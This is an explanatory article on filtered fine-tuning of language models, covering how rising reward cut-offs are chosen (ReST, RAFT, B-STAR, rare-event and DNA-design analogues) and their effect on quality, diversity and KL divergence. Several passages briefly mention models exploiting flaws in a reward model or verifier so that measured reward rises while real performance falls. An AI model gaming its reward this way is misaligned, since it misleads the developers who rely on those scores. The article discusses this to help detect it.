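# Rising reward thresholds in filtered fine-tuning: how the cut-offs are chosen and what they do to output quality and diversity

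## What filtered fine-tuning is and what a reward cut-off does

Filtered fine-tuning improves a language model using its own outputs. The model writes many answers to each prompt, a reward function scores them, and the developer trains the model further on the answers that score above a chosen value, the cut-off. The method is part of post-training, which turns a model that can only continue text into one that people can use. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists three kinds of post-training: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Filtered fine-tuning combines supervised fine-tuning with scores from a preference model or a checking program. Some developers keep the cut-off fixed, while others raise it during training so that the model learns from progressively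 better but fewer examples.

### The loop and its origins

The developer starts with a list of prompts and samples several outputs for each. At every step, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the software draws a token at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called temperature makes the probabilities more even, which gives more varied outputs. The reward function R then scores each output, and a filter keeps those with R > τ, where τ is the cut-off. Finally, an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of each token in the kept outputs.

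In this plain version, an output that scores 0.71 counts as much as one that scores 0.99 if both pass the cut-off. Rejected outputs play no part in training, so they become less probable only because probabilities must add up to one.

The idea is older than language models. In self-training, a classifier labels new examples and then learns from the labels in which it has most confidence. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Self-Training*, count it among the earliest methods for learning from partly labelled data. Choosing a threshold was already difficult, because a low one lets in wrong labels, a very high one relies too heavily on a confidence measure that may be biased, and the best value can change from one iteration to the next. Some of the schedules in the survey loosen over time, including one that admits a growing share of the most confident examples until it reaches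 half of the data. Rising reward cut-offs instead tighten over time. A likely reason for the difference is that a classifier's confidence becomes more reliable as the classifier improves, whereas an external reward function is no more reliable late in training than it was at the start.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration, in which a neural network learned to imitate the moves that a slow tree search found in the board game Hex. The network then guided the next search, which found stronger moves for it to imitate. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, used a similar loop for written reasoning. Their model wrote out its reasoning on each problem. They fine-tuned it on the attempts that ended in the right answer and repeated this until performance levelled off. Problems that the model never solved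 gave it nothing to learn from, so for those they supplied the correct answer as a hint and let the model reason towards it.

The name "rejection sampling fine-tuning" comes from *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023). Yuan and colleagues ran the loop once, sampling up to 100 solutions per question and keeping the correct ones. In the same month, Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues applied graded scores and a rising cut-off to machine translation in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (2023).

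### Two prompts and three cut-offs

The share of sampled outputs that clear the cut-off is the acceptance rate, α. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, define it both for a single question, as the probability that an output to that question passes, and globally, as the average over all questions. An invented example shows why both are needed. A model writes ten outputs to an easy prompt and ten to a hard one, and the reward function returns these scores:

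- Easy prompt: 0.97, 0.94, 0.92, 0.88, 0.86, 0.83, 0.78, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52
- Hard prompt: 0.84, 0.76, 0.71, 0.62, 0.55, 0.48, 0.41, 0.33, 0.27, 0.13

All twenty outputs together average 0.66. Filtering them at three cut-offs gives the following training sets.

| Cut-off τ | Kept, easy prompt | Kept, hard prompt | Overall acceptance rate | Mean score of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 3 | 55% | 0.84 |
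| 0.8 | 6 | 1 | 35% | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0 | 15% | 0.94 |

As the cut-off rises, the mean score of the kept outputs goes up and their number goes down. The hard prompt supplies 3 of 11 examples at the lowest cut-off, 1 of 7 at the middle one and none at the highest. When all prompts share a cut-off and get the same number of samples, each prompt's share of the training set is proportional to its acceptance rate. Between τ = 0.7 and τ = 0.9, the mean for the easy prompt's outputs rises from 0.865 to 0.943, so about a quarter of the overall gain comes from losing the hard prompt's lower scores.

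A developer can prevent this by selecting outputs separately for each prompt. Lambert describes a case with five prompts and four outputs each. Taking the best output for every prompt gives five examples with a mean score of 0.76. Taking the five best outputs overall gives a mean of 0.78, but one prompt then appears twice and another, whose best output scored 0.6, is left out.

Real training sets show the same imbalance. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems, 34 of them hard for the model, and kept the correct ones. Only 595 of the 7,961 kept solutions came from hard problems, and five problems had no correct solution at all. A single right-or-wrong filter, with a cut-off that never rose, was enough to reduce the hard problems' share of the solutions from 34% to about 7%.

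### One pool or a new pool each time

The pool is the set of scored outputs from which the developer selects. A stage is one pass of filtering and training on an existing pool, and a round begins when the developer samples a new pool from the current model. Gulcehre and colleagues call the filtering and training an "Improve" step and the sampling a "Grow" step. A reported rise in the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.9 could therefore mean that the developer filtered the same pool more strictly or that the developer applied the higher cut-off to a new pool.

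If the pool stays the same, raising the cut-off can only remove examples, so each training set is a subset of the one before. No later stage can train on anything better than the best output in the pool. In the example above, the hard prompt's best output scored 0.84, so a cut-off of τ = 0.9 removes that prompt permanently, however much the model has learned from earlier stages. Keeping the same pool costs less because the developer pays for sampling once and trains several times.

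If the model has improved, more of the outputs in a new pool pass at any given cut-off. Raising the cut-off may then only hold the acceptance rate steady, and the training set can even grow while τ rises. Prompts that had dropped out of the training set can also return. If each sample passes with probability α, the chance that at least one of m samples passes is 1 − (1 − α)^m. When the model has a 2% chance of scoring above 0.9 on the hard prompt, that comes to 18% for ten samples. If training has since raised the 2% to 10%, it comes to 65%.

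Chaudhry's experiment measures fairly cleanly how much new pools help. On 73 of the problems, one version of the model trained on a single draw of 192 solutions per problem. Another trained in three rounds of 64, drawing the second and third sets from the updated model, so both versions used the same number of samples. The three-round version solved 70.1% of test problems, compared with 66.9% for the single-draw version. The size of this 3.2-point gain is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 6.2 points and it comes from one synthetic task. The filter was the same in every round, so the gain cannot come from stricter selection.

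Developers also have to decide which model to train in each round. *AdaSTaR* (2025) distinguishes methods that restart from the base model every round, as STaR does, from methods that continue from the latest version. Gulcehre and colleagues continue from the latest version at a lower learning rate, because language models overfit small datasets quickly. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, restarted from the base model and found comparable results on the training task and much better transfer to other tasks. With restarts, the final model is fine-tuned only on the last and strictest selection, whereas a model trained continuously still carries what it learned from the looser early filters.

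### Where the score comes from

A reward model scores an output on a continuous scale. Developers usually train it on human judgements of which output is better. A verifier marks an output right or wrong, for example by comparing the final answer with a known solution or running a program against unit tests.

Raising the cut-off has no effect when rewards are only 0 or 1 because, as Singh and colleagues point out, every cut-off between 0 and 1 selects the same outputs. A developer who uses a verifier with such rewards and wants selection to tighten over time has to change something else, such as the difficulty of the questions, as in the schedule that Liu and colleagues analyse.

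Both kinds of score can be wrong. A reward model approximates human judgement and inherits the gaps in its training data. A verifier can accept a correct final answer reached through faulty reasoning, and Singh and colleagues saw substantially more such cases when they tried STaR's hints. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, describes how average reward can rise while real performance falls, as a model produces more of the errors that its verifier accepts.

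Best-of-N sampling uses the same scores but involves no training. When a user asks a question, the system generates N outputs, scores them and returns the best. It has to generate the extra samples for every question, whereas filtered fine-tuning tries to build that selection into the model's weights, so that a single sample is already good. A cut-off can also reject every output to a prompt, while best-of-N always returns one, however poor.

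### Measures of quality and variety

Mean reward is the average score of the trained model's outputs, ideally on prompts outside the training set. It is easily confused with the mean score of the examples that passed the filter, shown in the last column of the table above. On a fixed pool, raising the cut-off never lowers the mean score of those examples, even if the model's outputs get worse.

For tasks with a verifier, the usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n outputs per problem, counting the c correct ones and averaging the following quantity over problems:

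$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If two of ten outputs are correct, pass@1 is 0.20 and pass@5 is 0.78. The gap between pass@k at small and large k helps show how varied a model's outputs are. For example, a model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@10 of 50%, while a model that solves every problem half of the time has the same pass@1 but a pass@10 of 99.9%.

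Researchers measure single-attempt accuracy either by sampling the attempt or by taking the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding), and the two methods can give different results. Chaudhry reports both. A single round of filtered fine-tuning raised accuracy averaged over eight samples per problem from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, while greedy accuracy hardly changed from 67.3%. Part of the sampled gain may come from formatting, since a control that rewarded only a clearly stated answer raised sampled accuracy even more.

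Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the next token:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log \pi(a)$$

Here π(a) is the probability of token a. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, and a 99% to 1% split gives 0.06. Researchers usually average entropy over all the tokens of many outputs, as *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) does. A steady fall is a common warning sign. *What Broke & Why* (2026) documents a reinforcement learning run in which entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as a search agent stopped exploring. But the average can hide a lot, because a long solution may contain only one or two tokens at which the model chooses between methods.

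Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a new distribution p has moved from an old one q:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\,\log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The divergence between the new model and the old one is zero when the two are identical. If training reproduced the filtered distribution exactly, the divergence from the old model on a given prompt would be log(1/α), where α is the prompt's acceptance rate. If we treat the easy prompt's sample shares as its true acceptance rates, the divergence is 0.22 at τ = 0.7, 0.51 at 0.8 and 1.20 at 0.9. For comparison, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N sampling, or 1.40 when N is 10.

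Variety among outputs is harder to measure. Lexical variety is difference in wording, which researchers measure by counting overlapping words or phrases. Strategic variety is difference in how the outputs solve the problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) defines a strategy by the decisive step that shapes an argument. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ in mathematical tools, problem setup or viewpoint, such as coordinate versus classical geometry. They asked annotators to judge 80 pairs of solutions by these criteria and compared the judgments with two standard measures, one of word overlap and one of similarity in meaning. The measures erred in both directions. After light rewording, two solutions with the same approach could score as less similar than two with different approaches.

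Many accepted outputs can still contain little variety of either kind. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 53.3 correct solutions per question out of 100, with 5.25 distinct lists of equations among them. A 33-billion-parameter model produced 88.7 correct solutions but only 2.78 distinct lists, and fine-tuning that model on these solutions did not improve it. Even these counts probably overstate the number of strategies, because Yuan and colleagues treated 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different equations.

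## How the sequence of cut-offs is set

A developer who plans to raise the cut-off has to decide where to start, how far to raise it at each step and when to stop. In ReST, Gulcehre and colleagues chose the values by hand. Most other methods compute each cut-off from the scores of the model's latest outputs, and one searches for a new value in every round, so it can lower the cut-off as well as raise it.

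### A list of rising values

ReST raises the cut-off within a round, on a single pool. Gulcehre and colleagues build the pool by sampling translations from the current model and adding the original human translations. They score everything with a reward model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and then proceed as follows:

1. Compute the pool's mean reward V and choose a first cut-off τ₁ > V.
2. Train the model on the examples with R > τ₁ for as long as its average reward on held-out prompts improves.
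3. Choose τ₂ > τ₁, lower the learning rate and continue training the same model on the smaller set that passes.
4. Repeat for a chosen number of stages, then sample a new pool from the final model.

The condition τ₁ > V applies separately to each pool, so the cut-off can fall at the start of a new round and then rise again.

The cut-offs came from one list: 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. A cut-off of 0 means using the whole pool, and the mean reward on each dataset was no higher than 0.7. Runs with fewer stages skipped the lowest values. A German–English run with five stages started at 0.7, and a Chinese–English run with four started at 0.8. By the same rule, a two-stage English–Chinese run would have used only 0.95 and 0.99. Runs with different numbers of stages therefore also differ in how strict their first stage was, which makes them hard to compare.

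The rationale for τ₁ > V is that a model trained only on outputs better than the old average should itself average better than before. This holds if the model reproduces the filtered set faithfully, but then a much lower cut-off would also improve the average, since removing the lowest-scoring outputs always raises the mean of the rest. In the earlier example with two prompts, a cut-off of 0.3 removes only two of the twenty outputs and still raises the pool's mean from 0.66 to 0.71. The condition is therefore better understood as a minimum level of strictness.

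A hand-set list of cut-offs only makes sense for the reward scale it was written for. If another reward model scored most outputs between 0.4 and 0.6, a cut-off of 0.7 would discard nearly the whole pool. With a reward model that gives high scores, the same list might remove almost nothing until the cut-off reached 0.95. Equal steps can also remove very different shares of the data. In the two-prompt example, raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 removes 4 of 11 training examples, and raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 removes 4 of the remaining 7.

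The human translations have to pass the filter too. Gulcehre and colleagues include them to stop the model from drifting too far from the original data, but each rise in the cut-off removes those that the reward model scores below the new threshold.

### A separate cut-off for each prompt

To keep the hardest source sentences in the training set, Gulcehre and colleagues also tested two rules that set the cut-off separately for each prompt x. The percentile rule keeps the outputs that score above the p-th percentile of that prompt's own scores. The interpolation rule places the cut-off between the prompt's mean score and its best one:

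$$\tau_\gamma(x) = \gamma\, V_{\max}(x) + (1-\gamma)\, V_{\text{mean}}(x)$$

At γ = 0 the cut-off is the prompt's mean, and the developer raises γ at each stage. It has to stay below 1, because at γ = 1 the cut-off equals the best score and no output exceeds it. Applied to the two prompts from the earlier example, whose mean scores are 0.81 and 0.51, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Easy prompt: cut-off | Easy prompt: kept | Hard prompt: cut-off | Hard prompt: kept |
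|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared cut-off, τ = 0.9 | 0.90 | 3 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Percentile, p = 70 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.65 | 3 |
| Interpolation, γ = 0 | 0.81 | 6 | 0.51 | 5 |
| Interpolation, γ = 0.5 | 0.89 | 3 | 0.68 | 3 |
| Interpolation, γ = 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

The percentile rule keeps the same number of examples for every prompt, provided the developer samples the same number of outputs for each. Under interpolation, the number kept depends on how the scores are spread, and a single scoring error can change it. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives 0.99 to the hard prompt's worst output, which should have scored 0.13. At γ = 0.5, the cut-off rises from 0.68 to 0.79, and the prompt now keeps two outputs, including the bad one. The percentile rule at p = 70 would still keep three, so the bad output would make up a third of the prompt's examples instead of half. Interpolation also becomes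 stricter when the developer samples more outputs per prompt, because a larger sample tends to have a higher maximum but roughly the same mean.

Both rules keep at least one output from every prompt, even when all of its outputs are poor. At γ = 0, the hard prompt contributes an output that scored 0.55, while the easy prompt loses one that scored 0.78. If the hard prompt's outputs score lower only because the sentence is difficult, the best of them may be worth learning from, but if they are wrong, the model learns mistakes. In translation, both rules gave results similar to those of the shared list.

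### Keeping a fixed share of the outputs

*RAFT* (2023), short for reward-ranked fine-tuning, uses a top-fraction rule. In each round the developer samples a new pool, keeps the best-scoring share α and trains on it once. Gulcehre and colleagues describe it as a special case of ReST, with one stage per round and a cut-off at a fixed quantile of the current scores:

$$\tau_t = \text{the } (1-\alpha)\text{-quantile of the rewards sampled in round } t$$

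If the share of outputs kept, α, is 0.1, the cut-off is the 90th percentile of reward. Applied to each prompt separately, the rule keeps the best of K outputs, a share of 1/K. *RAFT* interprets the whole method as learning repeatedly from best-of-K outputs.

The share stays the same from round to round, but the reward that an output needs to get into it usually goes up. If the scores are roughly normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the top 10% begins at μ + 1.28σ. Here is how that works out for an invented model over four rounds:

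| Round | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Cut-off for the top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.74 |

As the model improves, its distribution of scores shifts up, which raises the 90th percentile. By round 4, the outputs have become so alike that the cut-off falls even though the mean score is still rising. Keeping a fixed share of outputs therefore produces a rising cut-off only while the mean grows faster than the spread shrinks.

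The rule uses only the ranking of the outputs, so rescaling the reward in any way that preserves their order does not change the selection. But the rule sets no absolute standard. If the model gets worse, the cut-off falls too, and training continues on the best outputs available, even if they are poor. *RAFT* recommends monitoring the filtered examples, which can reveal a flaw in the reward model before the fine-tuned model learns to exploit it.

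A top-fraction rule also changes what training optimises. Anil, Haque and colleagues work on diffusion models, which turn noise into images or other data step by step. They show that variants of RAFT implicitly maximise a reshaped reward while penalising distance from the original model.

### Rising levels in simulation and protein design

Engineers were raising cut-offs in stages well before anyone applied the idea to language models. In subset simulation, they estimate very small probabilities, such as the chance that a structure will fail under load. They define a series of levels b₁ < b₂ < … < b_m that come closer and closer to failure, and multiply the chances of getting from each level to the next:

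$$P(Y > b_m) = P(Y > b_1)\,\prod_{i=1}^{m-1} P(Y > b_{i+1} \mid Y > b_i)$$

If every factor is 0.1, four levels are enough to reach a probability of 1 in 10,000, with far fewer samples than a direct search would need. If the levels are too far apart, each step becomes a rare event again, and if they are too close together, the method needs too many stages. Engineers seldom know in advance where the levels should be, so they fix the share of samples that passes and set each level from the latest samples, much as RAFT does. They get new samples at each level by making small random changes to samples that have already passed it, rather than by training a model.

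The cross-entropy method replaces those random changes with samples from a learned probability distribution. The user draws samples, keeps the best few, refits the distribution to them and repeats. Reuven Rubinstein developed the method for rare events and later extended it to optimisation. *A Tutorial on the Cross-Entropy Method* (de Boer, Kroese and colleagues, 2005) introduces it. In a simple demonstration, the goal is to find the highest point of a curve with a peak at x = 2 and a slightly lower one at x = −2. The search starts from a normal distribution with a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 10. Each round draws 100 points and changes the mean and standard deviation to those of the best ten. The score of the worst of those ten is the current level. If most of the early winners lie near −2, the distribution may narrow too soon around the lower peak and stop producing points near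 the higher one.

Brookes and Listgarten (2018), in *Design by adaptive sampling*, used the same idea to design DNA sequences. Their generator is a neural network, and a second model, which they call the oracle, predicts a property of each sequence, such as how much protein it yields. A round of the method (DbAS for short) goes as follows:

1. Sample sequences from the generator, usually 500 to 1,000 of them.
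2. Find q_t, the Q-th percentile of their predicted values.
3. Set the level to γ_t = max(γ_{t−1}, q_t), so that it never falls.
4. Retrain the generator, weighting each sequence x by P(y ≥ γ_t | x), the probability that its true value y clears the level.

The default is Q = 90. Fannjiang and Listgarten (2020) also use this value in a later version, in *Autofocused oracles for model-based design*. In Brookes and Listgarten's tests, the exact value mattered little, and anything from 40 upwards worked well.

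The weights make the cut-off gradual. In the two-prompt example, a filter at 0.9 removes all of the hard prompt's outputs. Suppose instead that each score is a prediction with a standard error of 0.1. The hard prompt's best output, at 0.84, then has a 27% chance of a true score above 0.9, so it gets a weight of 0.27. An output at 0.97 gets a weight of 0.76, because its true score might be below 0.9. Over all twenty outputs, the hard prompt now supplies about 11% of the total weight. If the oracle has no error, every weight is 0 or 1 and the method becomes an ordinary filter. Brookes and Listgarten advise a lower Q in that case, so that enough samples have a nonzero weight.

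Never letting the cut-off fall would prevent the drop in round 4 of the table above. The cut-off would stay at 0.78, but only about 3% of the outputs would pass instead of 10%. A batch with scores inflated by chance could also raise the cut-off permanently.

An earlier DNA design method used a fixed cut-off. In tests by Brookes and Listgarten, it moved towards high-scoring sequences much more slowly than DbAS. However, it also kept old samples in its training set, which Brookes and Listgarten suspect was the reason, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether raising the cut-off helps.

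Predictions become unreliable for sequences unlike those that the oracle learned from, and a search for high scores tends to lead there. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, kept the rising level and changed the weight to

$$w_t(x) = \frac{p_0(x)}{p_t(x)}\; P(y \ge \gamma_t \mid x)$$

where p₀ is the original generator and p_t the current one. The ratio reduces the weight of sequences that the current generator produces more often than the original did, which keeps the search close to familiar territory. It also stops doubts about a sequence from compounding. Suppose that the generator fits its weighted data exactly and that the level stays the same for three rounds. Under DbAS, a sequence with a 27% chance of clearing the level ends up with a relative weight of 0.27³, or 2%. Under the revised method, called CbAS, the ratio cancels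 the earlier rounds of selection and the weight stays at 27%. With an error-free oracle and an exact fit, the two methods select the same sequences.

Fannjiang and Listgarten retrained the oracle in every round, giving more weight to the labelled examples that most resemble the generator's current output. This makes the scores more reliable in the region being searched, but the rule γ_t = max(γ_{t−1}, q_t) then compares a cut-off set using an earlier oracle with a percentile computed using the current one.

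### Searching for the cut-off in each round

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *B-STAR*, did not assume that the cut-off should rise. In each round they chose the sampling temperature and the cut-off together, by estimating which combination would produce the most useful training set. They measured usefulness with a balance score. For a question with n selected answers, n′ of them correct and distinct, the score is

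$$\text{bs} = \min\!\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},\, 1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}$$

The first factor measures whether the question has enough correct answers, and the second measures what share of the selected answers are correct. The target n* is the number of training examples that a round needs divided by the number of questions, rounded up. In the mathematics runs this was 67,500 divided by 11,500, which rounds up to 6.

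The paper describes a strict selection that keeps two answers, both correct, and a loose one that keeps all 64, of which 16 are correct. With n* = 6, the strict selection scores (2/6) × 1 = 0.33 and the loose one 1 × (16/64) = 0.25, both far below the maximum of 1. A filter that kept ten answers, eight of them correct, would score 0.80. Capping the first factor at 1 prevents easy questions from dominating, because correct answers beyond the sixth don't increase it.

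The search repeats these steps in every round:

1. Take 600 training questions and sample answers to them at each temperature from 0.5 to 1.2, in steps of 0.1.
2. For each temperature, try every cut-off from −1.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, and compute the average balance score of all 168 combinations.
3. Using the best combination, sample 64 answers to each of the 11,500 questions and keep those that score above the cut-off.
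4. Train the current model on them for 500 steps.

The method takes little compute because a developer tries out the settings on a small subset of the questions and can test all 21 cut-offs on the same scored answers. But it needs an answer key to count n′, so it cannot set a cut-off for open-ended writing or any other task where only a reward model scores the answers. It also picks the best training set for the coming round without accounting for how that choice will affect variety in later rounds.

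In the published mathematics run, the search set the cut-off at 0 in the first round and −0.1 in all the others, so the filter became slightly looser. This is hard to reconcile with the reward as Zeng and colleagues define it. An answer gets 1 point if it is correct, plus a score between −1 and 1 from a model that checks the reasoning steps. Correct answers therefore never score below 0, so at any given temperature, lowering the cut-off from 0 to −0.1 should add almost only wrong answers, which would reduce the balance score. Perhaps the code combines the two parts of the reward differently from the printed formula.

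### Scores that are only right or wrong

With a verifier that returns only 0 or 1, these rules have no cut-off to raise, and keeping a fixed share of the outputs does not help. If 40% of the pool is correct, the top 10% is an arbitrary quarter of the correct outputs, and if only 5% is correct, half of the top 10% is wrong. A cut-off that follows the 90th percentile jumps from 0 to 1 once more than a tenth of the outputs are correct, and then cannot rise further.

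When the filter keeps only correct answers, n′/n is always 1, so the balance score depends only on whether there are enough correct answers. Zeng and colleagues could adjust only the temperature in their coding experiments, where the reward came from unit tests.

A developer can bring back an adjustable cut-off by adding a graded score to the verifier, as Zeng and colleagues did in mathematics. Parekh and Goyal (2026) did something similar for reinforcement learning in *Drop the Act*. They trained a small classifier on a model's internal activations to estimate how much of a solution the model had written after its answer was settled. A correct solution earned a reward only if this estimate was below a cut-off. They kept the cut-off at 0.2 for a programming benchmark and 0.5 for three other tasks throughout training.

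### When to stop

Gulcehre and colleagues describe the end of a round in three different ways. In the main algorithm, they fix the number of stages in advance and use held-out reward only to decide how long each stage lasts. In their notes on the experiments, they continue to the highest cut-off, training for 500,000 steps per stage and keeping the model version with the best reward. In a theoretical appendix, they raise the cut-off until the model's average reward stops increasing. If reward peaks at a cut-off of 0.9, the appendix's rule ends the round soon afterwards, while the other two may continue to 0.99. In practice, they treated the number of stages as a setting to tune for each dataset.

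Held-out reward can show that the model is overfitting a small training set, because its outputs on new prompts get worse. But the same reward model scores those outputs, so if the model is exploiting the reward model, the held-out reward keeps rising and training continues.

The design methods have other stopping rules. Brookes and Listgarten suggest stopping when the generator's parameters barely change, or when the best value has not improved for a set number of rounds. In their experiments they used a fixed budget of 10,000 or 100,000 samples to make the comparison between methods fair. The demonstration of the cross-entropy method stops when the variance of its samples is close to zero. That suits a search for a single best point or protein, but a language model that wrote the same answer every time would have lost the variety that many of its uses require.

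## Mathematical analysis with unlimited samples

Suppose a developer could draw unlimited outputs and training exactly reproduced the distribution of the outputs they kept. Neither assumption holds in practice, but together they make it possible to separate the effect of the cut-off from the effects of small datasets and imperfect training, and to identify which parts of a rising schedule can matter.

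### The filtered distribution

Take a single prompt, and let p(y) be the probability that the old model writes output y. The outputs that clear the cut-off have a combined probability of α, the acceptance rate. A new model that matches the kept outputs exactly has the distribution

$$p_\tau(y) = \begin{cases} p(y)/\alpha & \text{if } R(y) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

This is the old model conditioned on clearing τ. Every surviving output becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/α, so if one survivor was three times as probable as another, it still is. The KL divergence from the old model follows directly, because the ratio of new to old probability is 1/α for everything the new model can write:

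$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\tau\,\|\,p) = \sum_y p_\tau(y)\,\log\frac{1}{\alpha} = -\log \alpha$$

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, propose this distribution, with a verifier as the filter, as the ideal target for training on reasoning problems. Of all the distributions that produce only passing outputs, it is the closest to the old model. To see why, let q be any other such distribution. Since p(y) = α p_τ(y) for every passing output,

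$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\tau) - \log\alpha$$

and the first term on the right is zero only if q equals p_τ. An exact filter therefore changes the model as little as possible while guaranteeing a score above τ.

Fine-tuning on the kept outputs minimises KL(p_τ‖π), where π is the new model. This divergence becomes large if π assigns very little probability to any output that the filter kept. As Kruszewski and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning with a verifier in effect minimises the divergence in the opposite direction, which penalises wrong answers heavily but does little to stop a model from dropping some of the correct ones. Filtered fine-tuning can still lose variety when the sample is small because training then fits the sample's frequencies instead of the original model's probabilities, as *TailSFT* (2026) notes.

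### When the average improves

Gulcehre and colleagues claim that a cut-off of at least the old model's mean reward V guarantees a better average. As noted earlier, much lower cut-offs also raise the average under exact fitting. The size of the gain follows from writing the old mean as a weighted average of the outputs above and below the cut-off:

$$V = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid R > \tau] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le \tau]$$

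Rearranging gives the improvement:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid R > \tau] - V = (1-\alpha)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid R > \tau] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le \tau]\big)$$

The right-hand side is positive whenever the filter removes some outputs and keeps others, so any such cut-off, however low, raises the mean.

ReST's condition is useful when the pool also contains human translations. If the reward model scores these below the old model's outputs, they lower the pool's average reward, and a very low cut-off could leave the new model worse than the old one. A cut-off at or above the old model's mean reward rules this out. The effect would be small in the German–English runs, where the pool held about 100 sampled translations for each human one.

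The claim also requires every prompt to have at least one passing output. In the earlier example, the hard prompt had none at τ = 0.9. The filtered distribution is then undefined for that prompt, and the model's answers to it depend on what it generalises from other prompts. As long as a prompt has some passing outputs, its share of the training set makes no difference under exact fitting, because the model learns the right distribution for each prompt separately. The crowding-out of hard prompts therefore results from limited data and limited models.

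### Stages on a fixed pool

In their theoretical appendix, Gulcehre and colleagues write the target of each stage as the pool's distribution restricted to outputs with R > τᵢ. This formula does not include the earlier cut-offs, so a model that fits its target exactly learns the same final distribution whether it trains at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in turn or only at 0.9.

If training with rising cut-offs does better in an experiment than a single stage at the final cut-off, the reason must be optimisation or limited data. For example, the early stages might give the model a better starting point before it trains on a small set, or the model might retain something useful from examples that the last filter rejects. Testing whether the early stages help requires a comparison with a single stage at the final cut-off, because the stricter final filter alone could explain a rise in reward from one stage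 to the next.

### What new samples save

The result is different when the developer samples a new pool in each round, because the cut-offs then apply to an improved model. A fixed cut-off still achieves nothing after the first round. Once the model writes only outputs that clear τ, everything in the next pool passes, so α is 1 and the divergence −log α is 0. The same is true of a verifier, since one exact round removes every wrong answer. In Chaudhry's experiment, new pools helped even with the same right-or-wrong filter, so real training falls well short of this ideal.

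Raising the cut-off lets the model keep improving, and raising it in steps greatly reduces the number of draws needed to find very good outputs. Suppose a developer wants 1,000 outputs from the original model's top 0.1%. Finding them directly takes about 1,000,000 draws. The developer could instead draw 10,000 outputs, train on the best 1,000, and repeat with the new model. The first new model produces only outputs from the original top 10%, so the best tenth of its outputs come from the original top 1%. The third selection gives the developer 1,000 outputs from the original top 0.1%, after only 30,000 draws in total. Under exact fitting, these 1,000 outputs have the same distribution as those found directly.

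With m equal steps, the total is 1,000 × m × 1,000^(1/m) draws:

| Steps | Share kept at each step | Total draws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 63,000 |
| 3 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 5 | 25% | 20,000 |
| 7 | 37% | 18,800 |
| 10 | 50% | 20,000 |

Three steps achieve most of the possible saving, and each further step adds another training run. For a given number of steps, keeping an equal share of samples at each step requires the fewest draws. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015) reports that equal step probabilities also minimise the variance of the estimate in multilevel splitting, the family of rare-event methods that includes subset simulation.

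The calculation assumes that 1,000 outputs are enough to learn each new distribution, including its best and rarest part. This assumption is strong because only about ten of the first 1,000 training examples come from the top 0.1%.

Raising the threshold in stages does not reduce the number of samples needed when the pool is fixed, because the pool has to contain the rare outputs from the start. Gulcehre and colleagues sampled 25, 100 or 1,000 translations per sentence, depending on the dataset. The chance that the pool contains at least one output from a sentence's top 0.1% is about 2% with 25 samples, 10% with 100 and 63% with 1,000.

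### Gains and losses when rewards are normally distributed

The increase in reward from a stricter cut-off depends on the distribution of scores. If scores are normal and the cut-off is z standard deviations above the mean, the mean rises by g = φ(z)/α standard deviations, where φ is the standard normal density and α is the fraction of samples kept. The variance falls to 1 + zg − g² times its original value.

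| Share kept | Cut-off (standard deviations above the mean) | Gain in mean (standard deviations) | Remaining variance | KL from old model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 36% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.75 | 17% | 2.30 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 10% | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 7% | 6.91 |

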